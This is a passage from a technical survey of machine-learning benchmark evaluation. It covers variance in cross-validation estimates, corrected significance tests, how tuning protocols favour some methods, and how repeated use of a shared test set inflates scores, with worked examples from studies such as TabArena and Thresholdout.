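| 100 examples, 20 features, lowest possible error 23% | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| 90 examples, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 200 examples, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |

These are small datasets. For ordinary linear regression with 20 features, the usual intervals became acceptable at about 400 examples, so the correction may matter little when the method is stable and the benchmark has thousands of examples. The simulations did not include neural networks or tuning inside the folds.

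The method also takes a lot of computation. Each division into ten folds requires up to 100 trainings, and the simulations used 200 random splits. If each training itself involves a search over 64 configurations on a held-out split plus a refit, one division requires up to 6,500 trainings.

### Testing the difference between two methods

Benchmark papers mostly compare methods, and the difference between two accuracies can be more precise than either accuracy. If two filters each have an accuracy of about 75 percent on separate sets of 1,000 emails, the difference has a standard error of 1.9 points. If both classify the same 1,000 emails, their shared errors cancel. If exactly one filter is right for 10 percent of those emails, the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or 1.0 point.

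Readers can't tell from published averages how often two methods disagree, so they can only make a rough check. In the graph re-evaluation by Errica and colleagues, the simple baseline led the best network by 2.1 points on PROTEINS, which has 1,113 graphs. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so that lead could well be chance. But if exactly one of the two methods was right on 10 percent of the graphs, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the lead would be fairly convincing. On ENZYMES, the baseline's lead of 5.6 points is twice the standard error of 2.8 points, again assuming independence. On NCI1, GIN's lead of 10.2 points is more than ten times the standard error, so noise can't explain it. These checks leave out the variation that comes from training.

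A researcher with the score from every split can use a test that allows for shared training data. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, consider J random splits with $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test examples. The researcher computes the difference between the two methods on each split, and the variance $s^2$ of these differences. An ordinary t-test takes the variance of the average difference to be $s^2/J$. The corrected version uses

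$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2 .$$

Suppose two filters differ by 1.5 points on average over ten random 90/10 splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The ordinary standard error is 0.63 points, which gives a t-value of 2.4, significant at the 5 percent level. The corrected standard error is 0.92 points, which lowers the t-value to 1.6, and the difference is no longer significant.

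Using more splits doesn't remove the need for the correction. With 100 splits, the ordinary standard error would shrink to 0.2 points, while the corrected one would still be 0.7. Without the correction, a researcher could make almost any difference significant by reshuffling the same data often enough.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by comparing a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset. The nominal false-positive rate was 10 percent. The ordinary test on repeated splits had a far higher rate, while the corrected test's rate was close to 10 percent or slightly below it. Using more than 15 splits hardly improved the corrected test's ability to detect real differences.

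The term $n_2/n_1$ is an approximation based on the assumption that the error on an example depends on the size of the training set but not on which examples are in it, so the corrected variance can be too large or too small. The derivation also uses independent random splits, so applying the formula to the folds of one cross-validation is a further approximation, though much safer than ignoring the overlap between training sets.

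### How large is each source?

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variance separately on five tasks. Two used images, two used text, and one was to predict how strongly short protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples, they trained a network 200 times with new random numbers for that source and kept the other sources fixed.

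To vary the data, they drew training examples at random with replacement and tested on the examples not drawn. This caused more variation than any other source. Weight initialisation generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same amount as the order of the training examples. On the three classification tasks, the variation from the data was close to what the formula for independent test examples predicts, so most of it comes from the limited size of the test set.

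To measure the noise from tuning, Bouthillier and colleagues ran 20 independent searches of 200 configurations each, using random search, Bayesian optimisation and a grid with slightly shifted values. The search seed caused about as much variance on average as weight initialisation. They kept the data split fixed during these searches, so the result excludes noise from the tuning split. The full effect of tuning is probably larger, especially with a small held-out split. The searches also covered only a few hyper-parameters per task.

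Researchers often report an average over several weight initialisations, which deals with one of the smaller sources. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this habit with a full repetition that draws new data and tunes again each time. If k runs share some source of luck, their results have an average correlation $\rho$, and the variance of their average is

$$V\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right),$$

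where V is the variance of a single run. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 runs is only as precise as averaging about nine independent ones. Randomising more sources lowers the correlation, so it makes the average more precise even though single runs differ more.

The experiments confirmed this. When only the starting weights varied, 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two full repetitions. When the data splits varied, they were equivalent to between two and ten. When everything except the tuning varied, they were equivalent to between two and 100, depending on the task. The 100 runs with a single round of tuning took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repetitions.

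Bouthillier and colleagues advise researchers to randomise as many sources of variation as possible: the data split, the starting weights, the data order and, if they have enough compute, the tuning. This takes no more compute than changing only the starting weights for the same number of final training runs, unless the researcher also repeats the tuning. The two methods being compared should use the same split in each run, so that the comparison stays paired.

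They also propose declaring method A better than method B when A wins at least 75 percent of paired runs and the confidence interval for that share lies above 50 percent. If both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and vary independently, A needs a true lead of 1.9 points to win 75 percent of the time. The 75 percent threshold is a convention chosen to fit typical published improvements.

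In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing one run of each method missed about 75 percent of real improvements and wrongly declared an improvement in about 10 percent of cases. The proposed rule, applied to 50 runs, missed about 30 percent and wrongly declared an improvement in about 5 percent of cases. By the paper's calculation, missing only 5 percent of real improvements requires at least 29 paired runs. Ten outer folds provide only ten pairs, and those are correlated.

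### Rankings that change with the split

Variation in the data can also change which method ranks first. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Many earlier papers had tested only on one fixed split of each of three datasets. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues trained four types of network on 100 random splits of each of eight datasets, with 20 weight initialisations per split and the same training procedure for every network.

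The table gives test accuracies for two of the datasets. GCN, GAT and MoNet are graph networks, and the last row is a version of GraphSAGE that takes the maximum over neighbouring nodes. The single-split columns show variation between training runs, and the "100 splits" columns also include variation between splits.

| Network | Cora, usual split | Cora, another split | Cora, 100 splits | PubMed, usual split | PubMed, another split | PubMed, 100 splits |
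|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 ± 0.8 | 79.0 ± 0.7 | 81.5 ± 1.3 | 79.0 ± 0.5 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 77.8 ± 2.9 |
| GAT | 82.8 ± 0.5 | 77.9 ± 0.7 | 81.8 ± 1.3 | 77.0 ± 1.3 | 69.5 ± 0.6 | 78.7 ± 2.3 |
| MoNet | 82.2 ± 0.7 | 77.9 ± 0.7 | 81.3 ± 1.3 | 77.7 ± 0.6 | 70.7 ± 0.5 | 78.6 ± 2.3 |
| GraphSAGE (maximum) | 77.4 ± 1.0 | 74.5 ± 0.6 | 76.6 ± 1.9 | 76.6 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 0.8 | 76.1 ± 2.3 |

GAT was best on Cora and GCN on PubMed with the usual split, but with the other split, GCN was best on Cora and MoNet on PubMed. GCN's accuracy on PubMed was 79.0 ± 0.5 on one split and 69.5 ± 1.0 on the other, so the error bars from repeated training did not reflect the 9.5-point change between splits.

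The GraphSAGE version consistently came last on Cora, by more than 3 points in all three columns. But GCN, GAT and MoNet were within half a point of one another on Cora across 100 splits, so their order could easily change on a single split.

The standard deviation itself can mislead when a small share of runs fail badly. GAT scored 85.7 ± 20.3 percent on a network of products sold by Amazon, a range that extends beyond 100 percent. Its median was close to those of the other graph networks, but 138 of its 2,000 runs had accuracies below 40 percent. Shchur and colleagues point out that the scores aren't normally distributed and add box plots to show their spread.

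Their error bars also leave out most of the noise from tuning, because they chose one configuration per network, based on its average accuracy over all the splits of Cora and one other dataset, and used it everywhere. A researcher who tuned separately on each split, with 30 validation nodes per class, would probably see more variation.

### Leads that depend on a few tasks

Many current benchmarks average the scores from several tasks, and the choice of tasks adds another kind of uncertainty. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on eight of the leaderboards and among 14 models on the other two, and applied three tests to the model with the better average:

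- Its average lead should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- It should win on more than 60 percent of the tasks.
- Reversing the ranking should require removing more than 20 percent of the tasks.

Suppose model A scores 14 points higher than model B on one task and 1 point lower on nine others. Model A leads by 0.5 points on average but fails all three tests, because it wins on only 10 percent of the tasks, its lead is only 0.1 standard deviations, and removing the task it wins reverses the ranking.

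The table shows the percentage of pairs that failed each test.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Lead too small | Too few wins | Too easily reversed | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
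| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
| TSFM (time series), absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM (time series), squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Of the 1,702 comparisons, 52 percent failed at least one test, though the share was below half on four of the ten leaderboards. This share is higher than the failure rate for each test alone because it includes every comparison that failed any of them. On HELM MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims of a new best result are concentrated. The failure rate changed little when anywhere from seven to all 57 MMLU subjects were used.

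Oh's tests measure how evenly a model's lead is spread over tasks, not whether the lead would reappear if training were repeated. A model can be reliably better on average because it is much better at a few tasks. When models on the time-series leaderboard were compared by squared error, 65 percent of pairs differed significantly in a standard rank-based test, and 75 percent failed at least one of Oh's tests. So at least 40 percent of pairs differed significantly and still failed at least one of Oh's tests.

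Passing all three tests does not rule out noise either. On the speech-recognition leaderboard, 54 percent of pairs passed, but only 9 percent differed significantly, because eight tasks are too few to establish most differences.

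## When does the tuning protocol favour one method over another?

A tuning protocol favours some methods when a rule applied to all of them helps or harms some more than others. This can change which method ranks first, even if every method gets the same data and the same number of configurations.

### Equal rules with unequal effects

| Rule applied to every method | Methods it tends to favour | Reason |
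|---|---|---|
| Report the winner's own tuning score | Methods with many hyper-parameters | Their configurations differ more, so the luckiest score is higher |
| Try only a few configurations | Methods with good default settings or few hyper-parameters | They need less searching |
| Refit on all the data if the method allows it | Methods that need no validation data | They train on more examples |
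| Train one model per configuration | Methods that average many models internally | The others miss the benefit of averaging |

To see the first effect, suppose two kinds of spam filter each have 50 configurations, all with a true accuracy of 80 percent. A researcher scores them by flat cross-validation on 900 emails. The first kind has one hyper-parameter, and neighbouring values give nearly the same predictions, so its configurations' scores have a correlation of 0.9. The second has several hyper-parameters and a correlation of 0.6. The earlier formula for correlated scores gives average reported accuracies of 80.9 percent for the first and 81.9 percent for the second. The second appears to be a point better, although both had the same tuning budget and are equally accurate.

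Outer folds remove this advantage, and extra hyper-parameters can then put a method at a disadvantage. A grid of 64 configurations covers 64 values of one hyper-parameter, but only four values each of three, or two values each of six. More hyper-parameters also give the search more ways to fit noise, as happened with Cawley and Talbot's many-parameter kernel.

Early stopping causes a different imbalance. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one after another and usually needs validation data to decide when to stop. With a 90/10 split and no refit, it trains on 810 of the 900 emails. Ridge regression can refit on all 900, so it gets 11 percent more training data under the same protocol.

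Tabular foundation models avoid this problem. These networks are pretrained on other data, take the labelled training examples as input, and predict new cases without changing their weights. They therefore need no early stopping and can use every example in the training fold. Some also have no recommended tuning, so a small tuning budget does not disadvantage them.

Averaging the predictions of several neural networks reduces their variance. Suppose half the variance is common to all networks trained on nearly the same data, and the other half differs from network to network. The table shows the variance that remains after averaging, relative to a single network.

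| | One held-out split | Average over eight inner folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 56% |
| Method that averages 32 networks internally | 52% | 50% |

The internal average has a large advantage with a single split, but most of it disappears with eight folds because the ordinary network then benefits from averaging too. The calculation assumes that all networks are equally correlated, although networks from the same fold would probably be more alike.

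### Choosing a winner by flat or nested scores

Selection optimism affects a comparison only if it raises some methods' scores more than others. Wainer and Cawley tested how often it changes the winner, using 115 two-class datasets and 12 learning algorithms, each with one to three hyper-parameters. They split each dataset in half six times. On one half, they scored every algorithm by flat five-fold cross-validation and by nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds. On the other half, they measured the accuracy of the winner from each procedure. Each algorithm had the same tuned settings in both cases, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of algorithm.

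The same method had the best flat and nested scores 62 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a random choice among the 12 methods. When only random forests, gradient boosting and a nonlinear support vector machine were compared, the best method was the same under both scores 71 percent of the time. On the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 examples, agreement rose to 71 percent for all 12 methods and 80 percent for these three.

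To judge whether the disagreements mattered, Wainer and Cawley set a threshold of irrelevance for each dataset. For each split, they calculated the gap between the nested estimate and the accuracy on the other half for each of the two winners, and took the smaller gap. They then averaged these gaps over the six splits. The median threshold was 0.4 percentage points and the mean 0.9. The difference in accuracy between the two choices was typically below the threshold, so the flat procedure, which needs less computation, usually led to an algorithm that was about as good.

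This comparison has a weakness, because gains and losses on a dataset's six splits can cancel out, while the gaps used to set the threshold can't. However, Wainer and Cawley also analysed every split separately and reached the same conclusion. They found that the choice of algorithm does matter, since always using random forests, the best algorithm on average, reduced accuracy by more than the threshold.

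The full ranking was less stable than the winner. The next table gives the average ranks of the five algorithms that did best under nested scores (lower is better).

| Algorithm | Hyper-parameters | Average rank, nested | Average rank, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Gradient boosting | 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 2 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
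| Combined nearest-neighbour classifiers | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Gradient boosting moved from third place to first under flat scores, which Wainer and Cawley suspect is due to its extra hyper-parameter. Their ranks for all 12 algorithms fit this explanation. The two algorithms with three hyper-parameters improved by 1.0 and 1.1 ranks under flat scores. On average, the five with two improved by 0.1 and the five with one fell by 0.2. These groups are small, though, and the number of hyper-parameters can't explain every change. Random forests and the neural network both have two, but random forests fell by 0.6 ranks and the neural network rose by 0.7.

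Wainer and Cawley therefore limit their conclusion to practitioners who want a good algorithm for one problem, and exclude scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. When two algorithms are nearly tied, picking the worse one makes almost no difference to a practitioner, but it leads a scientist to publish a false result.

Averaging over many datasets makes the scientist's problem worse, because it reduces noise but not consistent bias. Suppose flat scores favour one algorithm by 0.5 points on every dataset, and the measured difference has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a single dataset, the bias is hardly noticeable. Over 115 datasets, the standard error of the average falls to 0.19 points, so two equally good algorithms would probably appear significantly different.

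The conclusion also depends on the algorithms having few hyper-parameters. Automated machine-learning tools such as Auto-WEKA use flat cross-validation to choose both the algorithm and its hyper-parameters. Wainer and Cawley consider this justified when the algorithms have similar numbers of hyper-parameters. They are less confident about searches that include deep networks or XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting with many more hyper-parameters.

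### TabArena and the single split

Nested cross-validation prevents selection optimism from biasing the ranking, but the way a researcher builds the final models can still favour some methods. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) studied this with TabArena, a public benchmark for tabular data that they keep updating. They selected 51 of the 1,053 datasets they reviewed from earlier studies and compared 16 models in the first version.

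For most models, they tried the default configuration and 200 random ones, and scored each by eight-fold inner cross-validation. The outer loop was a three-fold cross-validation, which they repeated ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples and three times on larger ones. In total, they trained about 25 million models.

Erickson and colleagues list 13 earlier benchmarks, nine of which tuned on a single held-out split. They used their saved results to compare a single split with cross-validation, and found that a single split greatly underestimates what every model can achieve and favours models that already average internally.

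TabArena also shows how much the ranking depends on what happens after tuning. It reports each model with its default configuration, with the best configuration found, and with a weighted average of several configurations, called post-hoc ensembling. Ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000.

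| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| TabM (neural networks, averaged internally) | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |

CatBoost leads in the first two columns and RealMLP in the third. By these ratings, RealMLP would beat CatBoost in about 33 percent of comparisons with tuning alone and 61 percent with ensembling. RealMLP's lead over TabM is within the uncertainty of the ratings, but its move from last of these five to the top group is much too large to be noise.

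A benchmark without tuning would therefore favour CatBoost, whose default settings beat the tuned versions of XGBoost and RealMLP. Post-hoc ensembling favours RealMLP, which gained 220 points from it, compared with 14 for CatBoost. TabM, which already averages 32 networks, gained less than RealMLP but more than any of the boosted-tree models, so internal averaging explains only part of the differences in gain.

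The best protocol depends on what the user plans to deploy. Erickson and colleagues include ensembling because they want to measure peak performance, but it makes RealMLP's predictions about 21 times slower, going from 0.5 to 10.3 seconds per 1,000 examples. The middle column is more relevant to someone who needs fast predictions, and CatBoost and LightGBM do better there.

Limits on dataset size also affect the ranking. TabPFNv2, a foundation model, accepts at most 10,000 training examples. It outperformed the other models by a large margin on the 33 datasets within its limits. The leaderboard for all 51 datasets substitutes a default random forest's results for TabPFNv2's on the other 18, and TabPFNv2's best rating there is only 1414.

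The paper discloses that several of TabArena's creators also developed models that it ranks, including RealMLP and TabPFNv2. The creators share their code and predictions, so other researchers can check how much a ranking depends on the protocol.

### Better tuning or more averaging?

Except for the foundation models, TabArena averages the predictions of the eight models from the inner folds instead of refitting the winning configuration. Cross-validation can therefore help in three ways: it ranks the configurations more reliably, it lets the final predictor learn from all the training data, and it averages several models. Because the comparison with a single split combines these effects, it doesn't show that cross-validation chooses much better configurations.

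*Better by Default* used fixed hyper-parameters, so it had no configurations to choose between, and this separates the last two from the first. The next table shows how much the error fell compared with one model trained on four fifths of the data. Each range covers four collections of datasets, two for classification and two for predicting numbers.

| Model | One model refit on all the data | Average of five fold models |
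|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 3.7–5.0% | 3.4–5.3% |
| RealMLP | 2.6–5.3% | 5.1–7.7% |

Cross-validation with averaging improves results considerably even when nothing is tuned. For LightGBM, a single refit on all the data was about as good as averaging five models. On all four collections, averaging helped RealMLP more than refitting did. A benchmark that averages fold models therefore somewhat favours RealMLP over LightGBM, compared with one that refits a single model.

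Better selection also helps. In Schneider and colleagues' controlled comparison, test regret fell by half a point without any averaging of fold models. But better selection can't account for all of the improvement that Erickson and colleagues found.

TabArena's saved predictions would allow a more direct test without any new training. For each dataset, a researcher could choose one configuration by its score on the first fold and another by its average score on all eight, then use the average of eight fold models for both, so that any difference would come from selection. The researcher could also use the saved predictions to compare one fold model with the average of eight for the same configuration, which would show the combined effect of averaging and the extra data.

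For BeyondArena, which extends TabArena to 142 datasets, *Beyond IID* uses five repetitions of five-fold inner cross-validation on datasets with fewer than 500 training examples. Compared with eight folds, this improved the average rank of every model tested and left their order nearly unchanged. The paper presents the repetitions as a way to avoid overtuning. But its conventional models also average the predictions of all fold models, so the final predictor would contain 25 models instead of eight, which may explain part of the improvement.

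*Beyond IID* also criticises an earlier study for reporting gains from refitting without separating their possible causes. The study compared the refit model with one trained on a fixed 70 percent of the data and tuned on the other 30 percent, so the models differed in both the amount of training data and the way configurations were chosen.

### Shared preprocessing and calibration

BeyondArena provides two more examples of the same treatment affecting models differently. The first concerns grouped data, such as patients from several hospitals, where the test data come from hospitals absent from the training data. In datasets where each row has its own label, the benchmark removes the column that identifies the group, so that models don't rely on it. This improved the average rank of 71 percent of the models but made TabPFN-2.6, a newer foundation model, substantially worse. *Beyond IID*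 concludes that the benchmark understates this model's performance on grouped data. The rankings with and without the column differed considerably, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.43.

In the second example, the protocol favours the same model. BeyondArena uses log loss to score tasks with more than two classes. Calibration, which corrects predicted probabilities after training, often improves this score, but the benchmark leaves it out. The benchmark's paper reports that adding calibration improved every model except TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP, so leaving it out gives these two an advantage. The paper recommends calibrating the other models by default.

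BeyondArena also tunes conventional models over only 25 random configurations and doesn't tune the foundation models. BeyondArena lists the small budget as a limitation. A larger budget could help models such as RealMLP that gain a lot from tuning, so comparisons with foundation models apply only to the 25-configuration budget.

Agreement between benchmarks can't rule out a shared bias. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared its ranking on biomedical data with TabArena's for the 13 models they share. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.92, and the same five models ranked highest in both. The ranking therefore carries over to a different field, but the agreement would be just as high if both tuning protocols favoured the same models.

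Maintaining a benchmark makes some of these problems easier to correct. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) counts 27 models with public results on TabArena's 51 datasets, up from 16 at the start. But every new model must fit the existing protocol, so the benchmark's maintainers still have to decide whether an unusual method should get special treatment.

### Unequal tuning budgets

A new method has an unfair advantage if its developers tune it over hundreds of configurations and run the older method only with its default settings. The simplest remedy is to try the same number of configurations for each, but which method scores higher may still depend on that number.

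Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every budget up to the one used. Suppose a researcher has tried B random configurations, with scores $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(B)}$ in increasing order. If n configurations are drawn at random from these B, with repeats allowed, the probability that all of them are among the lowest i is $(i/B)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

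$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

The part in square brackets is the probability that the i-th lowest score is the best of the n. The curve needs no extra training because it uses scores the researcher already has.

Suppose five configurations of filter A have validation accuracies of 84, 85, 86, 87 and 88 percent. Five configurations of filter B have 70, 74, 84, 88 and 92 percent. The formula gives:

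| Configurations tried | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| 3 | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 90.3 |

Filter A is better for someone who can try only one or two configurations, and filter B is better for someone who can try three or more. If a paper reported only the best scores, 88 and 92, readers would not see how much B depends on tuning.

Five scores are too few to show exactly where the curves cross. The formula allows a configuration to be drawn more than once, which lowers the expected best score. If each configuration can be drawn only once, B already leads at two configurations, by 87.4 to 87.0 percent. With hundreds of scores and a small n, repeats are rare and the two calculations nearly agree.

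Selection optimism makes the curve rise even when tuning achieves nothing. A fairer way to compare methods is therefore to plot test accuracy. For each n, the researcher draws n configurations, picks the one with the best validation score, records its accuracy on separate test data, and averages over many draws.

### What counts as an equal budget?

The number of configurations tried is a poor measure of the tuning budget when methods differ in training time. If filter A takes one minute to train and filter B takes four, a researcher can try eight configurations of A or two of B in eight minutes. At that point A leads in accuracy by 87.8 to 86.2 percent, but after 12 minutes B leads by 88.4 to 87.9.

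Some methods also search hyper-parameters within a single training run. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues (2026) introduced *TabPack*, which trains tens or hundreds of small networks in parallel with random hyper-parameters. During training, it uses validation data to select a group of networks whose averaged predictions work well. On 17 medium-to-large datasets, it matched extensively tuned methods without tuning of its own settings.

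TabPack has a budget of one when the budget is counted in configurations, although its single run tries many networks. Computing time is a better measure. Gorishniy and colleagues found that one TabPack run on a MacBook took less time than tuning some of the competing methods on an industrial graphics processor (GPU). TabPack therefore keeps its advantage over those methods even when its internal search counts towards the budget.

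Equal time limits can still be unfair if the hardware suits only some methods. TabArena allows one hour to train a configuration on all eight inner folds. When Erickson and colleagues ran the neural networks TabM and ModernNCA on CPUs, about 16 percent of the runs reached the limit and stopped early. On GPUs, less than 0.1 percent did. The main results for these two models come from GPUs, while most other models ran on CPUs. This lets each model finish training, but an hour of training no longer costs the same for every model.

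The range of values to search is also part of the budget. A method does badly if none of the available configurations suits it, however many there are. Many of TabArena's models use ranges that their developers supplied or agreed to. For others, the benchmark's creators adapted ranges from earlier work and, for the tree-based models, ran experiments to improve them.

### Optimisers for language models

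Research on training language models shows how much a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate progress. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser (the rule that changes a network's weights during training), but many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives against it in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

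They first examined a training recipe that several of those papers had used for their AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser that was twice as fast as the original baseline might therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

Giving every optimiser the same hyper-parameter values can still favour one method over another. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

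Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately. They changed one hyper-parameter at a time, kept any improvement, and continued until no change helped. They did this in six settings with models of up to about 500 million parameters. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted good values from the trends in the smaller models, which takes far less computing than a full search.

Speed was measured by how much training text an optimiser needed to reach a given loss. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones were about 1.3 times as fast on the smallest models and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. With equal tuning, the best alternatives were still faster than AdamW, but by much less than the original papers had claimed.

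It also matters when the models are compared. The learning rate normally falls towards the end of training, and the ranking of two optimisers can reverse as it does. A comparison halfway through can therefore favour an optimiser that would perform worse by the end. Wen and colleagues compare the models only after each has finished its planned training.

Careful tuning didn't remove every disagreement. In another benchmark, Semenov and colleagues found that the optimiser Mars beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main cause is batch size, the amount of text used for each weight update. Mars reduces the noise in each update, which helps more when batches are small. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 0.1 million tokens (words or word fragments) per update, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. The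 two teams also tuned differently. In larger experiments, Semenov and colleagues reused learning rates from smaller models and left some optimisers untuned, while Wen and colleagues searched more widely and generally found that higher learning rates worked better.

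## What happens when many teams tune against the same benchmark?

When many teams measure their methods on the same test set, the published scores guide later work, so the test set gradually becomes tuning data. This happens even if every team tunes properly on its own training data. On two large image benchmarks and in public contests, this seems to have inflated scores much less than theory allows. On leaderboards for language models, a company may use the test set more directly, by testing dozens of versions of a model and publishing only the best.

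### How a clean test set wears out

Suppose ten teams a year work on a spam benchmark with 1,000 test emails. Each team modifies the best published filter, tunes it on the training data alone, and tests it once. Suppose also that no modification helps, so every filter has a true accuracy of 87 percent. Each modification changes, at random, whether the filter is right on about 25 test emails.

The test score of a modified filter then differs from its predecessor's by about 0.5 points (one standard deviation), and the best of ten gains about 0.8 points by luck. The next year, all ten teams start from that winner. Their new filters still classify most of the test emails as it did, so they keep most of its lucky gain. After five years, the record is about 3 points above the true accuracy, even allowing for later modifications that undo some of the earlier lucky gains.

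If 50 teams had instead modified the original filter at the same time, the best score would have been only about 1.1 points too high. The number of tests is the same in both cases, but the later teams' choices were adaptive because they used earlier test results to decide what to build on.

### Why adaptive choices are worse than a fixed list

The bound from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound applies to a list of filters that someone wrote down before seeing any test score. With 4,000 test emails and a list of 1,000 filters, there is a 95 percent chance that every filter's score is within 3.6 points of its true accuracy.

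Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that goes far beyond this limit. A contestant who knows nothing about the task does the following:

1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 percent.
3. For each email, take a majority vote among the kept lists, and submit the result.

With 4,000 test emails, a kept list averages about 50.6 percent correct. The vote combines hundreds of these tiny advantages. The table shows the expected test scores when half the emails are spam, so every submission's true accuracy is 50 percent.

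| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

The best single list comes from a fixed collection, so the possible error in its score grows very slowly, like $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for k submissions and n test examples. The vote depends on which lists the contestant kept. With 1,000 lists there are $2^{1000}$ possible selections, and the union bound would have to cover all of them, so the possible error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

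Ordinary feature selection can inflate held-out accuracy, much as submitting random labels can. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features of pure noise. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 percent on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50 percent.

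Checking each feature on held-out data uses up the data the analyst needs for the final measurement. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation wouldn't solve this problem, because the analyst would still use the same examples to pick the features and evaluate the classifier.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can use the training data freely but can learn about the held-out data only by asking the algorithm for an average, such as a filter's accuracy. The algorithm handles each request as follows:

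1. Compute the accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. Compare the difference between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the training accuracy.
4. If it is above, return the held-out accuracy plus random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

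Suppose a filter scores 88 percent on the training data and 87 percent on the held-out data. The analyst receives 88 percent and learns only that the two scores are close. If another filter scores 95 percent on the training data and 86 percent on the held-out data, the analyst might receive 86.3 percent, and the budget falls from ten to nine.

The method works because the answers hardly depend on any single held-out example, a property called differential privacy. An analyst can't fit a model to particular examples if the answers reveal almost nothing about them. In theory, the number of requests can grow exponentially with the number of held-out examples, provided that few requests exceed the threshold.

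In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When 20 of the features did differ between the classes, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the accuracy that Thresholdout reports can be off by as much as the threshold.

The formal guarantee requires far more data than most benchmarks have. For 1,000 requests, ten of which may exceed the threshold, the theorem's constants require about 69 million held-out examples to keep every answer within 5 points with 95 percent probability. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend these constants for direct use and chose looser settings for their experiment, so the proof doesn't cover the experiment's success.

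Many neural networks fit their training data almost perfectly but do much worse on new data, as GIN did on NCI1, so every request about them would exceed the threshold and use up the budget. The proof allows other sources for the first estimate, so a researcher could instead compare the held-out accuracy with the accuracy on a separate tuning split.

### The Ladder

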